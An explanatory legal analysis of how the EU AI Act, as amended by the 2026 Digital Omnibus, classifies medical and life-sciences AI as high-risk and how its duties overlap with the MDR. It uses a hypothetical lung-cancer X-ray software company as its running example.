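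Freezing the design is harder for machine learning than for most products because a model that worked well in 2028 may perform worse in 2031 on new equipment and different patients. The MDR also requires manufacturers to correct devices that no longer meet its requirements, so they cannot always leave their software unchanged.

Article 111(2) makes no exception for changes that improve safety. If the X-ray software began to miss tumours and only a significant redesign could fix it, the company would have to comply with the AI Act before releasing the new version. It might have to restrict or withdraw the old version in the meantime. A company that expects to retrain its software often may therefore do better to comply by August 2028 and have its plan for future changes approved at the same time.

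## Which medical and life-sciences uses of AI are affected?

Most AI that helps to diagnose or treat patients is affected. Device law requires a notified body to assess it, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. A smaller group of uses, including emergency triage, becomes high-risk in December 2027 because the AI Act lists them. Most AI for discovering and making medicines is not high-risk. But drug companies also develop diagnostics, run clinical trials and screen job applicants, and some of the AI they use for these tasks is high-risk.

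The most detailed guidance on classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, twelve days after the deal. The Commission's AI Act help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes them as a draft, with a consultation that ran until 23 July. It is unclear when the final version will come. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission intends to adopt it by the end of 2026, while *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says there is no formal timetable. The final guidelines will not be binding, though authorities will probably start from them. The draft needs updating because it quotes a definition of "safety component" that legislators have since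 changed.

### The test for medical devices

Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by a notified body. The software must also meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which requires it to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The European Commission points out that many programs do not do this. A program that applies a fixed, hand-written formula to a patient's heart rate could be a Class IIb device and still fall outside the AI Act. Whether the Act applies can therefore depend on the software's technique, which does not affect a product's class under the MDR.

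As a rule of thumb, devices of roughly Class IIa and above under the MDR, and most diagnostics under the IVDR, need a notified body, according to the lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculator of fertile days as an example of Class I software. It would not become high-risk by this route even if it used machine learning.

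The law firm Osborne Clarke appears to disagree. Its *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) says that makers of Class I software cannot rely on self-certification to avoid high-risk status. This is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1), which makes third-party assessment a condition of that status. The firm's argument starts from products such as toys, some of which makers may certify themselves only if they follow harmonised standards. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat following those standards as equivalent to a third-party check. But as the firm notes, the MDR does not require Class I makers to follow harmonised standards in order to self-certify, so the argument seems to support the opposite conclusion. Class I devices with a measuring function are a harder case, because a notified body checks that function.

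*Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA and Europe (2015–20)* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021) counted 240 AI and machine learning-based devices with CE marking, few of them in the high-risk classes. Those devices came to market under the older directives, which let manufacturers certify much more software themselves. Rule 11 has since moved a lot of software into Class IIa or higher. The share of AI devices that need a notified body is therefore probably well above what the 2021 count suggests, but that count cannot show by how much.

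### When the AI is only part of a device

AI can also be one component of a larger device. Lölfing's examples are AI that regulates dosing in an infusion pump and AI that controls a surgical robot. Such a component is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", a term legislators narrowed in the Omnibus.

A component still qualifies either through its safety function or through the danger if it fails. The European Union kept both alternatives and added four clarifications:

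- A component fulfils a safety function only where its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property (Article 3(14)).
- AI is not a safety component if its only job concerns non-safety aspects of things like convenience, automation, performance optimisation or quality control (Article 6(1a)).
- AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component anyway (Article 6(1b)).
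- A product does not meet the third-party assessment condition if it needs that assessment solely because of other risks, such as radio interference (Article 6(1c)).

According to recital 7, the old definition was unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than the dangers justified. But Article 6(1b) removes much of the relief in Article 6(1a). A feature that the manufacturer describes as an efficiency tool is still a safety component if an error would hurt someone. The European Commission's draft gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when the household wants the heating on is not a safety component.

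An MRI scanner is a Class IIa device, so it needs a notified body. Its manufacturer might add two AI features. One suggests the most convenient order for the day's scans. If it fails, patients only wait longer, so it is not a safety component. The other removes noise from the images, so a scan can take ten minutes instead of twenty. Its purpose is to optimise performance, but if it smooths away a small tumour, the radiologist may send a sick patient home.

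The noise-removal feature is probably still high-risk. The Commission's draft counts false negatives and performance drift as failures, although the danger has to be more than theoretical. A manufacturer might contest this by showing that errors in the image could not realistically change a diagnosis. It might also rely on the wording of Article 6(1b), which covers AI whose failure "would" endanger health, while the draft uses "could". The draft's section on regulated products has no worked example from medicine, so the question is unsettled.

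The new, narrower definition makes no difference if another company sells the same noise-removal algorithm as a separate medical program. The program is then a device in its own right, and it is high-risk if its class requires a notified body. The same is true of the X-ray software, so the 60-person company gains nothing. The change mostly helps manufacturers of hardware with minor AI features.

Article 6(1c) should change little for medical devices, since risks to health and safety are the reason notified bodies assess them. It may help makers of fitness trackers, which are radio equipment but usually not medical devices.

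### How common products come out

The table assumes that each product contains AI and that no grace period applies.

| Use | Medical device? | High-risk under the AI Act? | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that flags lung cancer on X-rays | Yes, assumed Class IIb | Yes | August 2028 |
| Dosing control in an infusion pump | Part of one | Yes | August 2028 |
| Noise removal in an MRI scanner | Part of one | Probably | August 2028 |
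| Companion diagnostic software | Yes, IVDR Class C | Yes | August 2028 |
| Calculator of fertile days | Yes, Class I | No | – |
| Scribe that only transcribes and summarises | Probably not | No | – |
| Patient chatbot with general health information | Probably not | No | – |
| Patient chatbot with personal treatment advice | Yes, usually Class IIa or higher | Yes | August 2028 |
| Emergency triage tool that is not a device | No | Yes, as a listed use | December 2027 |
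| Emergency triage tool that needs a notified body | Yes | Yes, by both routes | Unclear |
| Model that proposes new drug molecules | No | No | – |
| Software that ranks job applicants | No | Yes, as a listed use | December 2027 |

A companion diagnostic is a test that identifies which patients are likely to benefit from a particular medicine, or to suffer serious side effects from it. One example is a program that scores images of tumour tissue to decide who should receive a cancer drug. Because the program interprets a sample, it falls under the IVDR, which puts companion diagnostics in Class C, the second-highest risk class. A notified body has to assess it and consult a medicines authority. Whichever company markets the test under its own name has a provider's duties under the AI Act. If that company is a partner, the drug company still depends on the partner's timetable, because doctors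 may not be able to prescribe the drug without the test.

An AI scribe that only listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes probably has no medical purpose of its own. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, makes a similar distinction for emergency calls: a system that transcribes them and picks out keywords is not high-risk, but one that helps classify their severity is. A scribe that also suggests a diagnosis provides information for a medical decision, so Rule 11 puts it in Class IIa or higher. The vendor could add this feature in a routine update and turn an unregulated product into a high-risk one.

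Patient chatbots are harder to classify because small changes in the conversation can alter their legal status. Marsfeldt and colleagues examined a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke at home. Design researchers drew up ten questions about how it should behave and listed the options for each. Over three rounds, four legal scholars then reviewed what each option would mean under EU law. The group concluded that the chatbot's role, how directly patients could act on its answers and whether it took the initiative all affected its status. If it gave general information about strokes, it would likely fall outside medical device law, but advice tailored to one patient could amount to suggesting a treatment.

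These are expert judgements, not decisions by notified bodies. Many companies seem to ignore the question. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, 59% of which posed as medical experts, some with titles such as "Doctor". As of September 2024, none was approved as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia.

A general chatbot does not become a medical device when a doctor asks it about a drug dose, because its status under the MDR depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose. The provider still has to be careful how it markets the chatbot. In the draft, the European Commission says that if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose will include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is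 not enough if the provider's own examples promote those uses.

Taken literally, this could make almost every capable chatbot high-risk, since most can rank a list of patients by urgency. That would be strange for a category the Commission itself describes as limited. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the MDR's reliance on the manufacturer's own claims.

A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to rank patients in its emergency department changes the system's intended purpose, so it also takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

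### Healthcare uses on the Annex III list

The clearest healthcare use in Annex III is emergency care. In the draft, the European Commission gives these examples of high-risk systems:

- software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment
- an assistant that listens to emergency calls for signs that someone's life is in danger
- a chatbot that judges how urgently people in a mental health crisis need help

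Software that schedules appointments, plans the use of beds or confirms a patient's identity before a procedure does not count as emergency triage.

Access to public healthcare is also on the list. If a health authority uses AI to decide who is eligible for a mammogram and invites them, the system is high-risk. AI that only identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, provided nobody uses the result to prioritise or exclude them. A system that allocates scarce hours of home care is high-risk. In health insurance, AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals is high-risk, but AI that processes claims is not. Osborne Clarke warns that a company selling health predictions could also come under the insurance rule if insurers foreseeably use its results and the company has not clearly ruled out that use.

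A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision, because the European Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. A vendor also cannot avoid this classification by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission considers their combined effect on the decision. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. For example, an exempt system could show rescuers where casualties are and what their body temperature is, as long as it does not rank the casualties.

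Biometric categorisation may be the Annex III entry that most surprises medical companies. It covers AI that uses biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics and sort people by them. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft treats health as one of those characteristics, and heartbeats, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and brain recordings as biometric data. One of its examples is a system that analyses how patients walk and sorts them into early and advanced stages of disease.

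On this reading, much ordinary diagnostic software could be on the Annex III list, including an ECG program that sorts patients by their risk of heart failure. The X-ray software might be on it too, since an X-ray also records a physical characteristic, although X-rays are not among Osborne Clarke's examples. Legislators probably did not want to regulate diagnosis under a heading about biometrics, since they had already covered it in device law. But medical companies have good reason to ask the Commission to clarify this in the final guidelines, because it could affect when their duties start.

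### Which date applies if a system is high-risk by both routes?

Suppose a Class IIa program assesses patients' symptoms and vital signs on arrival and decides who sees a doctor first. It is high-risk under Article 6(1) because it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, and it is also high-risk under Annex III because it performs emergency triage. It would have to comply by August 2028 under Article 6(1), but by December 2027 under Annex III.

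Article 43(3) sets the procedure, which is the one in device law, but not the date. Recital 40 gives the two dates and the European Commission's draft repeats them, but neither addresses systems that fall under both routes.

The draft's passages on triage leave unclear whether a system can be high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Article 6(2). The European Commission writes that a listed triage system that is a medical device is "also" high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets the conditions, which suggests that both routes apply. It then says that such systems are high-risk under Article 6(2) if Article 6(1) is "not applicable", which suggests that the first route displaces the second. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes concurrently, but does not say which date would follow.

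For a medical device that is also on the Annex III list, the literal argument for December 2027 is stronger than the case for August 2028. A system stays on the list when it also meets the conditions in Article 6(1), and nothing in recital 40 exempts it from the earlier date. The case for August 2028 rests mainly on good sense. Legislators gave makers of regulated products more time and chose device law's procedure for systems in both categories, so it would be odd for a device to lose the extra time because it is also on the list.

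A cautious company would therefore prepare for December 2027. For the grace period, it would also be safer to make the first sale before that date than to count on having until August 2028. For a Class I triage tool, the date is clearly December 2027, because only the Annex III route applies.

### The research exemption

Medicines law, unlike medical device law, is not listed in Annex I of the AI Act. An AI system therefore does not become high-risk just because a pharmaceutical or biotech company uses it to develop a product that needs approval from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's medicines regulator.

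Much of their work is also exempt from the AI Act altogether. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Omnibus amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but left these two unchanged.

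The word "solely" limits the first exemption. A biotech company's own model for predicting how proteins fold should qualify, as long as the company uses it only for research. A general chatbot does not qualify, even if every chemist uses it, because its developer did not build it specifically for science. This rarely matters, since summarising papers and writing code are not high-risk uses. A research model loses the exemption if doctors start using it to choose treatments.

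The exemption is most open to dispute in clinical research. Osborne Clarke concludes from the draft guidelines that AI which monitors or sorts trial participants using biometric signals would get no special treatment for research, because classification depends on intended purpose. That may be right for a monitoring platform sold to both hospitals and trial sponsors, but it is less convincing for a tool that a sponsor builds for one study and then retires. If the tool's only purpose is scientific research, Article 2(6) excludes it from the Act, so there is nothing to classify, and non-binding guidelines cannot change that. It remains unclear whether a commercial trial, which a company runs to get a drug approved, is purely "scientific" research.

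### From drug discovery to the factory

Drug-discovery software that proposes molecules or predicts toxicity is not a medical device, and the AI Act does not list its use as high-risk, so it would not be high-risk even without the research exemption. The EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI in the medicinal product lifecycle also sees little risk at this stage, because a model that performs badly mainly harms the company using it. The EMA expects more from companies once the results become part of the evidence for approval.

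In clinical trials, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is often stricter than the AI Act. For the late-stage trials that decide drug approval, it wants companies to lock their models before they open the data, and it does not accept models that keep learning during the trial. In March 2025 the EMA accepted an AI tool as a trial method for the first time. The tool, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists judge the severity of a liver disease from biopsies. As a research-only tool, it would probably be exempt from the AI Act. The same software sold to hospitals for diagnosing patients would be a diagnostic under the IVDR and most likely high-risk under the AI Act.

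"Recruitment" in Annex III means hiring staff, so software that searches health records for suitable trial participants does not fall under that heading. But Osborne Clarke suggests that a camera system that recognises participants at dosing visits, without asking them to present credentials, could count as remote biometric identification, which Annex III also lists.

The Omnibus changes one rule that matters for trials, Article 60 of the AI Act, which lets companies test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before it goes on sale. Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III, but the Omnibus extends it to AI under the product laws in Section A, including the MDR and IVDR. A drug company could use it to test a companion diagnostic on patients. However, device law's rules on clinical studies still apply. Article 60 also limits a test to six months, with one possible six-month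 extension, and many cancer trials take longer than that.

In manufacturing, the main rules on AI will come from medicines law. In July 2025, the Commission published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, covering AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. In these applications, the draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes large language models. A model that checks vials for cracks, for example, would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Under the AI Act, this inspection is normally neither a device nor a listed use.

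The rules may differ for robots on the same production line. The European Commission's draft cites a vision system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area as an example of a safety component of machinery. Under the deal, the detailed requirements for such a system are to come from machinery law and will fall mainly on the robot's manufacturer, not on the drug company that buys the robot.

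For many drug companies, the first high-risk duties will instead come from using AI to select job applicants or manage staff. Annex III covers these uses, and the deal delayed the duties to December 2027. Scientific and small employers are not exempt. If the X-ray company buys a program to rank applicants for an engineering job, its duties as a deployer of that program will start eight months before its own product has to comply.

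## How far do the AI Act and the medical device rules overlap?

The two sets of rules overlap most in their procedures. Under the MDR, the X-ray company already has to manage risks, run a quality system, document its software and monitor it after sale. The AI Act requires all of these again and adds requirements for AI, the biggest being detailed rules on training data and automatic logs. It adds very little to the MDR's rules on incident reporting and registration.

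### The duties side by side

The table compares the company's existing MDR file with the AI Act's duties as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up version of the amended Act. "Repeats" means work for the MDR should cover most of the duty, "extends" means the company has to widen something it already does, and "adds" means it has to start something new. These labels are unofficial judgements.

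| Duty in the AI Act | What the company already has under the MDR | What the AI Act requires on top | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A risk file on missed tumours, false alarms and misuse | Risks to fundamental rights, and effects on children and other vulnerable groups | Extends |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Clinical data that represent the intended patients | Origin, labelling, gaps and biases of the data used to build the model | Adds |
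| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A description of the software, its design and its tests | Data practices, computing resources, accuracy for groups of patients | Extends |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Traceability of the product from maker to hospital | Automatic records of how the software runs | Adds |
| Instructions and transparency (Article 13) | Purpose, performance, limits and risks | Accuracy metrics, suitable input images, planned changes, help with interpreting the output | Extends |
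| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design that reduces user error | Measures that help radiologists overrule the software and not rely on it too much | Extends |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | A clinical evaluation showing that the software performs as claimed | Declared metrics, and control of feedback loops if the software keeps learning | Mostly repeats |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Protection against unauthorised access | Defences against attacks on the training data or the model | Extends |
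| Quality management (Article 17) | A quality system for the whole device | Procedures for managing data | Mostly repeats |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | A monitoring plan and regular safety reports | Checks on continued compliance with the AI Act and on interaction with other AI systems | Extends |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Reports of serious incidents | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights law | Adds a little |
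| Registration (Article 49) | Registration in the EU's device database | Nothing, unless the software also has a use listed in Annex III | No effect |

### Risk and quality management

Most device makers organise this work around two international standards, ISO 14971 for risk management and ISO 13485 for quality systems. Under ISO 14971, a company identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them, judges what remains and updates its conclusions as data come in from use. Article 9 of the AI Act prescribes nearly the same cycle, so the X-ray company doesn't need a second process. Under both the standard and Article 9, a company should first make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training.

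The AI Act requires the company to look for more kinds of harm. ISO 14971 covers damage to health, property or the environment, whereas Article 9 also covers fundamental rights. Suppose tests suggest that the software finds 96% of lung cancers in men and 84% in women. Under the MDR, the company might conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks for both sexes, because radiologists working alone would miss more. The AI Act also requires it to consider whether the gap amounts to discrimination and what it can do about it. Article 9(3) limits this duty to risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the company isn't responsible for the fact that some patients never get an X-ray.

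The two laws also phrase the final test differently. The MDR requires the company to weigh remaining risks against the benefit to patients. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" and doesn't mention medical benefit. A notified body would probably accept the same reasoning for both, but the company has to show that it has addressed both tests.

The two sets of rules overlap most clearly in quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen things that a quality system must cover, including design control, testing, record-keeping, contact with authorities and the responsibilities of management. A company that follows ISO 13485 will already have procedures for most of them. The main gap is data management, where Article 17 requires procedures for everything from collecting and labelling data to storing and filtering them.

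### Training data

Device law mostly concerns the data that show how the finished software performs. In the 2025 FAQ, the MDCG and the AI Board write that the MDR requires clinical data to be robust, reliable and representative of the device's intended use. Article 10 of the AI Act reaches further back, to the data from which the model learned. It covers three kinds:

- training data, from which the model learns its parameters
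- validation data, which developers use to tune the model and its learning process
- testing data, which give an independent check before sale

Suppose the X-ray company trained its model on images from three large university hospitals and wants to sell it to small hospitals across the EU. Article 10 would require it to record where the images came from, why the hospitals originally collected them, and who marked the tumours. It would also have to state its assumptions, such as that a radiologist's report is a reliable sign of cancer. It would then compare the patients and equipment in the data with those in the hospitals it wants to serve. If few images came from the portable machines that small hospitals use, the company would have to say how it will address that gap.

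Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that a company can obtain and process a dataset lawfully and still fail to meet Article 10 if the data do not represent the patients well enough. For example, permission to use the images from the three university hospitals would not make those images suitable for a rural clinic.

The MDR may already cover some of this. The MDCG and the AI Board also write that training data must be representative of the intended patients, citing the MDR's general rules on documenting a device's design and testing. On that reading, a thorough notified body could already ask the X-ray company about its training images. But the MDR has no detailed list like the one in Article 10, and a company could reasonably have prepared its file without one.

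The AI Act also gives the notified body stronger powers, because Article 43(3) brings parts of the Act's Annex VII into the device assessment. The notified body gets access to the training, validation and testing data, can run its own tests, and may in some cases examine the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the model before applying again. Retraining could cost a small company far more than extra documentation.

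### Logs

Both laws require traceability, but of different things. The MDR requires each device to have a unique identifier so that authorities can trace it through the supply chain. Article 12 of the AI Act requires the software to record events automatically while it runs. These records should help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the hospital monitor the software.

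Article 12 does not specify what a medical log should contain. Khan and Saeed go beyond what its wording strictly requires and suggest recording model versions, inputs, outputs, times, user interactions, cases where a user overrode the system, and adverse events. A smaller log for the X-ray software might contain the time, the software version, a reference to the image, the score and whether the software raised a flag. If a hospital replaced its X-ray equipment and the software started to miss tumours, the company could use the log to check whether the scores had changed on the day of the switch, which a standard MDR file would not show.

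The company has to keep the logs for a period that suits the software's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short here, since a missed lung cancer can take longer than that to be discovered. The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If the software runs on a hospital's own servers, the hospital may hold them instead.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no metric or minimum, which leaves much to the provider. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

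The same arithmetic applies to lung cancer. If 50 of 10,000 X-rays show a tumour, the company's software flags 45 of them, along with the X-rays of 500 healthy patients.

| | The company's software | A program that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found (recall) | 45 of 50, or 90% | 0 of 50, or 0% |
| Flags that are correct (precision) | 45 of 545, or about 8% | No flags |
| Correct answers overall (accuracy) | 9,495 of 10,000, or about 95% | 9,950 of 10,000, or 99.5% |

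A useless tumour-detection program can have higher accuracy than a useful one, so a sensible provider would report recall and precision. The provider must still decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra tumour found. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that this is a value judgement as well as a technical one, and that technical standards are unlikely to settle it. The AI Act does at least require the provider to name and justify its metrics in the technical documentation.

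Device law, which the paper does not examine, already forces this choice on the X-ray company. Its clinical evaluation has to show that the benefit of finding tumours outweighs the harm of unnecessary scans. If a notified body accepts that argument, it is hard to see how the software could fail Article 15 on the same evidence. The AI Act therefore mostly repeats the MDR on the overall level of accuracy.

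The AI Act goes further on groups of patients. The technical documentation must state how accurate the system is for each specific group the company intends it to be used on, and the instructions must do so where appropriate. Measuring this reliably takes a lot of data. If half of the 50 tumours were in women, the gap between 96% and 84% would mean that the software found 24 of 25 tumours in men and 21 of 25 in women. A difference of three patients could easily be chance. To measure a recall of around 90% to within three percentage points, the company would need nearly 400 cancers in each group. At the rate in this example, that means almost 80,000 X-rays per group, unless the company deliberately collects extra cancer cases. Combined groups, such as older women from an ethnic minority, would need even more data.

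### Oversight, instructions and security

The AI Act's human oversight duty is formally new but changes little in practice for the X-ray software. Article 14 requires the company to design the software so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, and ignore or stop it. The software's intended purpose already meets most of this requirement, because a radiologist reads every image.

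The remaining issue is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Radiologists who get used to the software may look less carefully at images it has not flagged, and so rely on what was meant to be only a second look. The company could reduce this risk by showing the flag only after the radiologist has recorded a first opinion. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, so a good MDR file might cover the problem, but Article 14 of the AI Act names it.

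Human oversight can also conflict with patient safety. The 2025 FAQ warns that the design of a highly autonomous surgical robot should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if this would leave the patient at risk. Article 14 allows for this because it requires a stop function only where appropriate and proportionate, and that function must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The company then has to work out in its risk file when stopping is safe.

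The instructions for use need more extensive changes. The X-ray company's current leaflet should already cover the software's purpose, performance and limitations. To meet Article 13, the company would have to add the accuracy metrics it used, known circumstances that reduce accuracy, any changes approved in advance and, where relevant, the kinds of image the software can handle and how hospitals can collect and read the logs. Much of this would help a hospital choose between two products.

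The MDR's cybersecurity rules already require the company to protect the software against unauthorised access. The AI Act also requires protection against attacks specific to machine learning. An attacker might add mislabelled images to the training data, or alter an X-ray in a way that a radiologist wouldn't notice but that makes the model miss a tumour. Ordinary measures such as access controls help against both, but the company would also need to test the model itself.

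### After the software is on sale

The company can base its monitoring plan under Article 72 on its MDR monitoring plan. According to the FAQ, the one major change is that the company must, where relevant, examine how its software interacts with other AI systems. For example, a hospital might use a second program that reorders the radiologists' worklist according to the X-ray software's flags. A small change in the number of flags could then delay the reading of other patients' images. Under the plan, the company must also check that its software continues to meet the AI Act's requirements.

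The AI Act's deadlines for reporting incidents closely resemble those in the MDR, but for medical devices Article 73(10) limits the AI Act duty to breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 73*). If the software misses a tumour and the patient is seriously harmed, the company reports it under the MDR alone. If the company discovers that the software discriminates unlawfully against women, it reports that under the AI Act, to an authority that the member state has chosen for the purpose. A fault that harmed a patient and also broke discrimination law could still require two reports.

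Hospitals that identify a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets this as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The AI Act's duty to register high-risk systems in its own EU database applies to uses listed in Annex III. The X-ray software is high-risk as a medical device, so the company has to register it only under the MDR. An emergency triage device is a harder case because it is high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III. The authorities write in the FAQ that "Annex I alone should prevail" for such devices, which would suggest no second registration and a start date of August 2028. However, this is in an answer about conformity assessment, so it is risky to rely on it for anything else.

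### What a company can combine

The AI Act already had several provisions for combining the two sets of rules before the 2026 deal:

- Article 8(2) lets providers build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into what they already do under product law.
- Article 9(10) does the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for quality systems.
- Article 11(2) requires a single set of technical documentation for both laws.
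- Article 72(4) lets providers use their existing monitoring plan, as long as it achieves an equivalent level of protection.
- Article 43(3) puts the AI Act's requirements into the assessment that the product law already prescribes.

The X-ray company therefore needs one risk file with extra entries on discrimination and over-reliance, one technical file with new chapters on data and logs, and one application to one notified body. The MDR's rules on sampling still apply, so if a manufacturer has twenty similar Class IIb products, the notified body would not have to examine all twenty technical files before certification just because the products contain AI.

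In the 2025 FAQ, the authorities "strongly encouraged" manufacturers to use these options, but added that products must still comply fully with both laws. The company can therefore combine its documentation, but must still include everything both laws require. If its MDR file doesn't explain how experts labelled the training images, the company must add that information even if it uses Article 8(2).

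The FAQ helps show which parts of the two laws belong together, but it is less help in deciding how much evidence is enough. Many of its 36 answers restate the two laws side by side, without marking clause by clause where one document would satisfy both. On training data, where the company most needs advice, the authorities put off explaining how Article 10 applies to medical devices until the Commission has published general guidelines. They describe the FAQ as a first set of answers, and it is not legally binding.

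### Duplication or complement?

EU legislators say in recital 37 that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it. To support this view, they list the risks they believe the Act addresses, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. The MDCG and the AI Board agree, arguing that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

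That account is fair for data governance and logs, but not for every duty. Recital 37 lists poor accuracy, but preventing it is the main purpose of a clinical evaluation for diagnostic software. The legislators were less categorical in recital 5 of the same law, where they justify the Commission's new power to limit the Act's requirements partly by the need to minimise "duplications". That power would have little point if the two laws never duplicated each other.

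Quality management is the strongest example for the industry associations' complaint about paperwork that does not make devices safer. The company's engineers already work under audited procedures, and describing those procedures again in the AI Act's terms will not help the device detect more tumours. The general parts of risk management and the overall accuracy requirement also support the associations' complaint.

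Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026). They accept that a company can go through one integrated assessment, but point out that it still has to meet both sets of requirements. In their view, the overlap raises development and approval costs and lengthens reviews by notified bodies. One of the five authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, another works for a law firm, and the others are academics. The article is an expert commentary, not a study of what companies spend.

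Their legal point is correct, and it holds even for duties that complement each other. Their evidence on the burden is weaker, because the delayed launches and withdrawn products they cite are mainly problems manufacturers reported under the MDR. The AI Act's high-risk duties for devices have not started, so the only costs they can have caused so far are those of preparing for them.

It is harder to judge whether the additional duties make patients safer. Khan and Saeed note that programs for radiology and pathology typically lose accuracy when hospitals use them on different equipment or on patients unlike those in the training data. Article 10 is aimed at that problem. The industry could reply that a good clinical evaluation would expose the problem anyway, because if the software works on a representative sample of patients, it matters little which images it was trained on.

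This reply is strong for large groups of patients. It is weaker for changes after the sale and for small groups, where even a well-designed study may include too few cancers to reveal a problem. A company that knew its training data contained almost no images from portable machines would know to test those machines separately. It could then use logs to check whether performance was slipping in a particular hospital. These safety gains are plausible, but nobody has measured them yet.

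The legislators' case looks less consistent given how the rules treat software that hospitals build for themselves. Under the MDR, a hospital that meets certain conditions can make a device for its own use without a notified body. Such a device is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, as the authorities confirm in the FAQ. A hospital could therefore train its own lung cancer software on a few thousand local images and use it on its patients without meeting Article 10, while the X-ray company would have to document its data in full for a product that does the same job. Bias and poor robustness are just as possible in the hospital's version. The MDCG and the AI Board acknowledge the risk and have promised further guidance on these devices.

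## What does the deal do to reduce duplicated work?

By itself, the deal removes almost no duplicated work for makers of medical devices. By September 2027, the Commission must decide which AI Act duties could be limited for these makers and publish guidance on combining the rest. The deal also extends some concessions for small companies, but a company of 60 people already had most of them. Article 2(13), a new paragraph in the AI Act, could reduce duplication the most, but its value to the X-ray company depends on rules the Commission has yet to adopt.

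### A power to limit duplicated duties

Under Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products covered by Section A laws. The duties in question are in Articles 9 to 15, which run from risk management to cybersecurity, and in Articles 17 to 25, which include quality management, record-keeping and the duties of importers and distributors. The European Union set two conditions:

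- The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty that the Commission wants to limit.
- The limit must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

The Commission can limit a duty under the AI Act "to the extent that" device law is equivalent. If it finds that risk management under the MDR protects patients' health as well as Article 9 of the AI Act does, it could stop applying the part of Article 9 about health. It could not drop the whole article, because Article 9 also covers discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights.

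Device law can pass this test without mentioning AI, because Article 2(13) requires only equivalent protection, which a general rule on quality systems or documentation can provide. Official summaries obscure this. The Council's statement on the final adoption, republished by the EU's diplomatic service as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a mechanism for sector laws with "similar AI-specific requirements". The MDR has none, so on that description the Commission could do nothing for the X-ray company.

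The Council's statement also says that the Commission will use "implementing acts", but the law requires delegated acts, as CMS's *EU AI Act Developments* (2026) reports. According to Agence Europe, the Council's press release in May also said "implementing acts". Some law firm articles repeated this, including White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Orrick's article also gives the deadline as 2 August 2028, which is a year too late.

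The type of act determines who can block it. A committee of member-state representatives supervises implementing acts, and Parliament has no veto over them. Either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act from entering into force.

### When would a limit take effect?

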